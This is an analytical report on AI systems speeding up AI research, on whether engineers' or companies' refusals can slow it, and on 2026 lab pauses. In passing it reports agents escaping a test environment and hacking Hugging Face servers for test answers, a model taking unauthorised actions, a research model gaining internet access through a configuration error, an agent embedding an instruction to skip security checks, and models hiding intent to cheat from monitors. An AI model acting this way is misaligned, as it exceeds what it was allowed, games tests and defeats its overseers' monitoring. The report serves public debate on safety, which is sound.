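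METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This concern is plausible, but the removed evidence includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of its assessment. Competition therefore affects both how fast companies pursue self-improvement and how well the public can judge it.

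Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose compute contributes growth at a rate *c* and software at a rate *a*. If compute keeps growing as before, software must speed up by a factor *m* to double the total:

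*c* + *ma* = 2(*c* + *a*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

If compute previously contributed between 50% and 100% as much as software, *m* is between 2.5 and 3, the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the doubling is also uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. This gives a speed-up in labour of between 4 and 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

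The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on assuming that labour counts for half of research output. If it counted for 70%, the same reasoning would give between 2.7 and 4.8 times, before the adjustment for easy ideas. Self-reports are poor confirmation too, for the reasons METR gave about surveys. More alarmingly, Cotra suggests that the acceleration could compound, which on a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the rate, which has doubled once, will double again or stay where it is.

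### A line drawn in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. The policy therefore treats a gradual change as either past the threshold or not.

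The threshold proved awkward to apply. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version of the document called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

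On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. It said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

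Counting expected progress is sensible, since a company that waits for proof will act late. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the date of crossing depended heavily on who did the analysis and how much they were willing to infer. A threshold like this gives the company an occasion to refuse, but the company still has to decide when the threshold has been reached.

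### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind did not report the same acceleration, which suggests that self-improvement does not follow automatically from having capable models. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch adds that, according to the model's documentation, it reached neither of DeepMind's warning levels for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration.

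A month later, by contrast, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview published on 29 November, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is the partial grade. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he did not claim the process runs by itself, and he stressed continued human oversight. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

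The two accounts can be reconciled. If easy ideas are running out, as Cotra says, a lab may need more and more AI help just to keep its old pace, so AI could contribute a lot to progress even if progress isn't speeding up. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why the lab had released four models in five weeks. These were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, and a company can release variants more often without improving its best model any faster. The lab's view may also have changed within the month, or a chief executive speaking to the *Financial Times* may have wanted to sound no less advanced than Anthropic.

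The laboratories' figures are hard to compare. DeepMind's 88% is the share of code changes that involved a person in some way, which leaves 12% that did not. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research in which Claude did most of a task under supervision, so one lab could have both numbers. The reported rates of progress, double at Anthropic and steady at DeepMind, are easier to compare. However, each company uses its own index, and METR's figure for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the laboratories measure progress.

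### Self-improvement as a plan

The early handovers may have happened without much thought about where they led, but companies now pursue automated research openly. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had developed the intern, which Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes as a system for well-defined tasks. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal, so the announcement is weak evidence of the system's ability. But the company had named the property and the date eleven months earlier, which is strong evidence of intention.

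Anthropic is more ambivalent. In June 2026 it wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Four months later it filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. Lawyers put many warnings into such documents to protect companies from lawsuits, so one shouldn't take this one as a confession. But investors who buy shares because of that plan will expect the company to carry it out.

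Two start-ups with almost the same name focus almost entirely on AI self-improvement. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, founded Recursive to build AI that improves itself. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips it runs on, so that better chips would train better models, which would then design even better chips. They had worked on the same idea at Google, which uses AI to help lay out its own AI chips. About two months after Ricursive's launch, investors valued it at $4 billion.

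These start-ups are unlikely to give up self-improvement because they exist to pursue it, whereas an established developer could give it up and continue with slower research. The start-ups also make it less likely that a refusal by the large companies would permanently keep self-improvement out of AI development, although a start-up without a frontier model to begin from would probably take much longer to achieve it.

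### What the "self" is

Sceptics question whether AI's current role in AI research counts as self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw AI's growing part in research as the beginning of full automation and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said that experiments in which models try to train better models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

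*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) helps make the dispute more exact by distinguishing three cases according to what changes and for how long. A coding agent that corrects a mistake and then forgets the correction has improved only locally. If it saves the correction and uses it in later jobs, it has adapted persistently. Development becomes recursive when the agent changes its procedure for deciding which corrections to save. The paper adds that whether development is recursive has no necessary connection with how intelligent the system is.

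Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give a similar definition in terms of learning. A system learns a policy *h* from experience *E* and an inductive bias *B*, meaning the preferences that guide its choice among policies that fit the data:

*h* = *A*(*B*, *E*).

In ordinary machine learning, people fix *B* beforehand, whereas in recursive self-improvement the system improves both *B* and its method for improving *B*. A person may still approve each change under this definition, so a process can be recursive without being full self-improvement, and removing people from it is a separate decision.

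Under these definitions, the self-improving system at Anthropic seems to be the company as a whole. Claude writes training code, other copies of Claude check it, people choose the problems, and together they produce a new model. This process speeds up as people do less of the work, so it remains a concern even though a sceptic can fairly say that no machine has improved itself.

Salvaggio's stronger objection is about judgement. He cites a technical paper to argue that every self-improvement loop depends on some signal to replace a human judge. Programming has good signals because tests pass or fail, and developers train models with rewards of that kind. Choosing a research question has no such signal. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which agents received research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents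 could handle the engineering, but they kept following approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting over.

This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which agents far outdid two researchers, because those agents had a score to raise and the conference agents didn't. Together the two experiments suggest that AI can already do a large part of AI research once a person has defined a score for the question. Relying on a person for this limits full self-improvement more than partial self-improvement, in which people still supply the questions. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

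A flawed benchmark can also cause a lasting fault in a system that improves itself. Pu and colleagues describe a test of Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improving it. Researchers planted tasks in the benchmark that rewarded skipping a standard security check on websites. The first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A person reviewing each change might have caught the instruction, which is a reason to keep human review even when it slows the work.

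### Copied, intended and uneven

The leading AI companies have adopted AI in their own research in parallel. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, AI writes most of Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI has built its AI research intern. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted in March that AI already generated about half of new code at Google. These companies have different owners and earn their money in different ways, yet none of them kept AI out of its own research. One would expect this if partial self-improvement takes little extra work once a model programs well. If Anthropic had refused to use AI this way in 2025, it would probably have delayed partial self-improvement at the frontier by months at most.

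Parallel adoption is weaker evidence about what a joint refusal could have achieved, because nobody attempted one. It also doesn't distinguish the effects of technical logic from those of rivalry. A company with no competitors would still have wanted its engineers to work faster, but it might have waited for better ways to check the code.

The announced goals suggest that companies did not merely drift into self-improvement. Altman's dates and Anthropic's business plan describe something people are trying to bring about, and people can change their plans. But these companies also expect to lose if a rival gets there first. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that expectation is accurate, particularly when developers redact the evidence on how fast they are progressing.

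The differences in how much each company's research has sped up leave the most room for choice. If Anthropic's pace of progress really has doubled and DeepMind's has not, then capable models and plenty of money aren't enough to produce the acceleration. Something about how a company organises its research must matter too. Without Anthropic, research at double speed might therefore have arrived later, by however long the next developer takes to match it. OpenAI has not published comparable figures, so the delay could be anything from a few weeks to more than a year.

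People still take part in 88% of DeepMind's code changes, and it would help to know why. If DeepMind keeps them involved by choice, it is turning down automation it could have, and the figure should stay high as its models improve. If its agents aren't yet good enough to work alone, the figure should fall with each new Gemini. DeepMind could settle the question by publishing the figure every few months, along with how often reviewers reject changes the AI proposed.

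## What an individual engineer's refusal can change

Engineers at frontier companies build the agents and automate the research, so why don't those who are worried refuse? An engineer's ability to refuse can mean three things. The engineer may be free to refuse without suffering much for it. The refusal may delay the feature, change its form or prevent it. And the engineer may be able to keep refusing when the request returns with a new manager or a tighter deadline. An engineer can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

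Suppose a company asks an engineer to build a feature that lets its AI agent spend customers' money without asking them first. She refuses, and her manager doesn't hold it against her. If a colleague can do the job next week, her refusal delays the feature by a week at most, and not at all if the release was already waiting for a security test. She is free to keep refusing for years, but her refusals make almost no difference.

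Now suppose only two people at the company could build the feature. If she refuses, the other has to finish something else first, and the feature comes two months late. If both refuse, the company needs six months to find and train someone. But a rival was going to release the same feature three months after the original date. If *w* is the delay at the company and *g* is the time by which the rival trails it, the delay at the frontier is

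min(*w*, *g*).

Together the two engineers therefore delay the feature by six months at their company and by three months at the frontier. While she was willing to do the work, her colleague could have refused without delaying anything, but now that she has refused, his refusal would delay the company by another four months.

### The replaceability argument

Engineers who have doubts about their work but carry on often give a reason like this:

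1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. That person will do it as well as I would.
3. That person will do it as soon as I would.
4. My refusal won't affect what anyone else decides.
5. So my refusal changes nothing.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. George learns that if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man. Williams used the case to argue against judging actions only by their results, and George may have good reason to refuse even if the weapons get made. But the argument for taking the job also depends on a factual claim about results, and each of its premises can be false.

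The first premise is doubtful where skills are scarce. When a specialist leaves the industry, companies bid up the pay of those who remain, which attracts some newcomers and makes some projects too expensive. If a 1% rise in pay brings in *ε*% more specialists and leads companies to hire *η*% fewer, one departure shrinks the workforce by

*η*/(*η* + *ε*)

of a person. With *η* = 1 and *ε* = 4, the industry loses a fifth of a person, and with *ε* = 1/4 it loses four-fifths. Few outsiders can train a frontier model at short notice, so *ε* is probably small. But frontier companies are rich enough that higher pay may hardly reduce their hiring, so *η* may be small too, and the loss could be anywhere between almost nothing and almost a whole person.

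The second premise can be wrong in two ways. A replacement may be less skilled, which slows the work, or less careful, which makes the result more dangerous. George's replacement would have been worse for the world than George. The risk of a worse replacement is the best argument for a cautious engineer to stay, but it only works if caution changes what the engineer builds.

The third premise is usually false because handing over work takes time, but the delay is often short. Its value depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. One engineer's refusal might delay the work by a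 week or two, which is too short for that kind of research but might be long enough for the company to finish a test it would otherwise have skipped.

The fourth premise leaves out what colleagues learn from a refusal. Many engineers may privately share a worry while each assumes that the others are not worried. When one of them gives up money or a job over it, the rest learn that at least one colleague takes the worry seriously, and they may be more willing to speak up.

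Even if all four premises are true of each engineer, they may be false of the engineers as a group. A company can replace any one member of its training team but can't replace the whole team within a week. If only one company's staff refuse, a rival still limits the delay to *g*. If the rival's staff refuse too, *g* grows along with *w*, so a refusal across companies could achieve much more than the same number of refusals at one company.

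### When AI writes the code

An engineer's power to hold up a project depends on how much the employer needs them, and AI is reducing that need. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at the big AI companies. So if an engineer refuses to build a feature, a colleague can give the specification to an agent and perhaps have a working version the same day.

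AI also reduces the number of people who have to agree to build a feature. Suppose a company has ten engineers who could do the work, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. If the feature takes eight people, the company has only about a 5% chance of finding enough. If AI agents cut the number needed to two, the chance rises to about 99%. Refusals would then rarely stop the feature, even though each engineer is as likely to refuse as before.

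Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave an AI a single general prompt to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so. The result was poor, mainly because he had so little computing power. Knowledge of how to train a model is becoming less scarce, but the chips remain scarce and belong to AI companies.

Not every engineer loses power in this way. People at Anthropic still choose problems and judge results better than Claude does, and as agents take over the rest of the work, more depends on those people. Losing the person who decides which training runs are worth doing might badly delay a company that would hardly notice losing a programmer. But there are few such people, they are often senior, and many own a lot of the company's stock.

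### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal by technology workers came before AI could do much of their work. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its part in the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned.

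In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The staff got the contract dropped and about half of the promise they wanted. Outside academics and the press had also criticised Google, so the staff can't take all the credit, but it is hard to believe that the company would have dropped the work if its employees had been happy to do it.

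Google's staff refused effectively in 2018, but they did not stop Project Maven. The Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and expanded it. Google's promise lasted until February 2025, when the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Its executives partly attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

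### A petition that managers signed too

In July 2026 employees of rival frontier companies campaigned together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signers, warns that automated AI research could take AI capabilities beyond what people can understand or control. It says that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

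Signing the statement was not a refusal, since nobody who signed promised to stop working on anything. The statement also doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed too, so it did not simply set workers against managers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. Support from company leaders makes the statement more credible as a description of the industry, but it also suggests that the request required little sacrifice from the companies.

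John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing anyway. He wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, meaning that people share a view and know that others share it. Signing has its own risks, however. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names.

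Within about a week, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to it with proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. In September, Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" for a three-step plan and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

The statement doesn't deserve all the credit for this. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get answers to a test. Gottheimer mentioned such escapes before he mentioned the statement. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI. The same events probably influenced the signers as well as Gottheimer and Amodei.

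### One resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" but did not claim that their safety work was fake. He said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

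The researchers Coxon describes are applying the replaceability argument to a rival company instead of a colleague. He thinks some of them exaggerate the threat from rivals. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure would do later.

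He gave up his stock by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, though he still has stock in OpenAI. An engineer with no savings, or one whose visa depends on the job, would be less free to do the same.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The resignation persuaded Hubinger to speak, but he stayed in his job. Coxon was also due to testify to New York's city council in October at its speaker's invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to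 appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing the senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. But the article appeared four days after he resigned, and legislation usually takes longer than that to draft. It also offers no evidence that any of the three senators changed position because of him. Amodei's essay came out within a week of the resignation too, but Coxon's departure was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in November, but the company's leaders made that decision. Coxon drew attention to the race, but there is no sign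 that losing one researcher delayed anything Anthropic built.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People who stay can object from inside only while their employer keeps them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

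The three denied this in an open letter a week later. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

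Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make AI safer. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for doing their jobs. The case is evidence about how long critics can stay inside a company. It doesn't show what happens when engineers decline to build a feature, because none of the three had refused to build anything.

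In the letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They also said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. But nobody has measured the effect. One rough test would be whether a larger share of OpenAI's employees withhold their names from the next public statement than in July.

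### Alone and together

No single engineer in these cases demonstrably kept a feature out of frontier AI, or even delayed one, by refusing to build it. The public record probably misses some small successes, because teams don't announce that they dropped an idea nobody wanted to work on. Still, Coxon seems to have had far more effect by describing what he had seen than by withdrawing his labour, and AI agents will make that difference larger. But it is hard to keep describing what happens inside a company, because a person can resign only once and knows less about the company every month after leaving.

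Engineers acting together have more power over their employer than over the technology. Google's staff changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. *Pacing the Frontier* has signers at most of the rival companies, an advantage Google's staff lacked. So far the signers have used it to ask for government help.

Engineers could go further by pledging not to work on one clearly defined step, such as letting AI approve its own successor without human judgement. The pledge could take effect only once a set share of researchers at every leading company had signed, so that nobody would have to go first and no company would be the only one to lose staff. Less scrupulous companies could still hire people who hadn't signed, and some signers would break their word. The threat to refuse would be serious only while companies need many people to do the work, so engineers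 who want to use it have a reason not to wait.

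## What happened when AI companies held features back

A company can reassign work that an engineer refuses to do, but when the company itself refuses, the work stops at that company and the result depends on what its rivals do. AI companies have held back models, features and training runs often enough to give some evidence of what happens next, though most of it comes from 2026.

The cases can be compared on six points: what the company held back, what it gave up by doing so, whether it led its rivals, whether they matched it, how long the refusal lasted and how it ended. These are prominent cases that the companies announced themselves, so they probably make the industry look more responsible than it is. Companies have left no record of the times they quietly dropped a feature because a manager was worried, or considered holding a model back and then released it.

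### A chatbot and a voice

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such a model could do. Google had demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By March 2023, the public could use both Claude and Google's new chatbot, Bard.

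If Claude was ready by the summer, Anthropic's restraint delayed the first widely used chatbot of this kind by perhaps four or five months. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and may have lost a great deal by doing so. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, although a little-known company might not have attracted so many. At least two companies were holding back until a third company's release led them to stop.

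OpenAI held back voice cloning for longer. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, but gave access to only a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. A year later it still had not released the model to the public. The start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since 2023, so fraudsters could get cloned voices elsewhere and OpenAI's refusal probably prevented little harm. The refusal also cost OpenAI little, because it could use the same technology for ChatGPT's preset voices and earned most of its money from other products.

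### Limiting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a much more valuable system, Claude Mythos Preview. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, mainly ones that maintain or defend important systems. By July the model had a successor, Mythos 5.

OpenAI later did something similar, restricting the strongest hacking abilities of its model Astra after it found two previously unknown software flaws during testing and combined them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such restrictions affect fewer customers than withholding a whole model, because most customers don't need to break into computers.

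Limits on public release do not slow AI self-improvement. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview in its own research before the public had access to it. A company that fears what a model might do internally has to limit its own use or training of the model.

### Reasoning that people can read

People or software can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of cheating. Developers could train models to reason in a form that nobody can read. In December 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego tried this with a small model, which fed its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. It got 97% of the answers right on a test of logical planning, against 77.5% for a version that reasoned in words, and it needed fewer steps. On school mathematics problems, it got 34% right, against 43% for the version that reasoned in words.

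Because these results are mixed, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning in words gives up little. In July 2025, researchers from several rival companies and other organisations jointly urged developers to preserve readable reasoning while they could. Even when a model still reasons in words, training can make that reasoning less revealing. OpenAI found in 2025 that punishing a model for writing down an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and cheat anyway.

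In late 2026 OpenAI was still reading its models' reasoning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company has accepted this extra computing, but it hasn't yet faced the harder test of giving up a much better method to keep reasoning readable.

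### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar safety policies. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 without ever having announced a pause under it.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its promise to delay development was competition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the start of the company's argument, which was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic argued that the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often gave no clear answer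 about whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument is serious, but all of it except the point about politics could have been made in 2023. Anthropic made the promise when it was unlikely to have to act on it soon, and withdrew it when keeping it might have begun to hurt its business. The original promise is therefore weak evidence of what the company would have done under pressure.

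In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The exception allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

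These conditions would prevent OpenAI from copying a careless rival. But suppose three companies have the same clause and one of them releases a system with weak safeguards. Another can then lower its safeguards to slightly above that level, and the third can cite both to justify doing the same. Each company would be following its policy, and all three could end up close to the weakest standard. But in 2026 OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. It began rewriting the framework in August, after deciding that Astra might have reached the most dangerous level for cyberattacks.

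### The pauses of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work gradually. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

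Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the August announcement of this pause with Anthropic's statement a few days earlier that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that one of the two incidents that led to Anthropic's pause occurred during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after persuading itself that it was in a simulation, despite evidence that it was on the live internet.

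OpenAI had to stop again in September, pausing the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed frontier training by 23 October, less than eight weeks later. Its work during the pause included building an offline environment and using its strongest models to look for ways out, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

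All of these pauses followed incidents, and it is easier for a company to stop and repair a fault it has just discovered than to give up a feature that works. Continuing would also have had drawbacks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Another escape could have brought lawsuits or regulation just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

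Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that companies need predictable, verifiable pacing, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's record supports his point, because outsiders could not have predicted its actions from its policies. It announced no pause in the more than two years that its formal promise to pause was in force, then paused within months of dropping the promise.

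### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

The most direct test for self-improvement came in September, when Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in but more capable could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps, which were letting in outside evaluators, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in evaluators, who can check whether a slowdown is happening but don't slow anything down.

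In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed a law with a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own for each new model that advances the frontier. It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

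Alongside the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If that is right, the delay differs from the summer pauses, because the company stopped before anything had gone wrong with the model.

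Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

### How much time the measures buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where people can no longer stop it, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days, or less than three months, even if all progress halted during each wait. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

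His figure is too generous to Anthropic in one respect, because research would not halt. The company's staff could carry on with the previous model. Let *W* be the length of the wait and *r* the factor by which the new model would speed up research compared with the old one. In *W* days the old model supports only as much progress as the new one would support in *W*/*r* days, so each wait costs

*W*(1 − 1/*r*).

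If each new model makes research 50% faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by less than 5 days, or 28 days over six generations. Waiting 90 days would delay research by 30 days each time, or about six months over six generations. The delay is therefore greatest when a new model is a big advance, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

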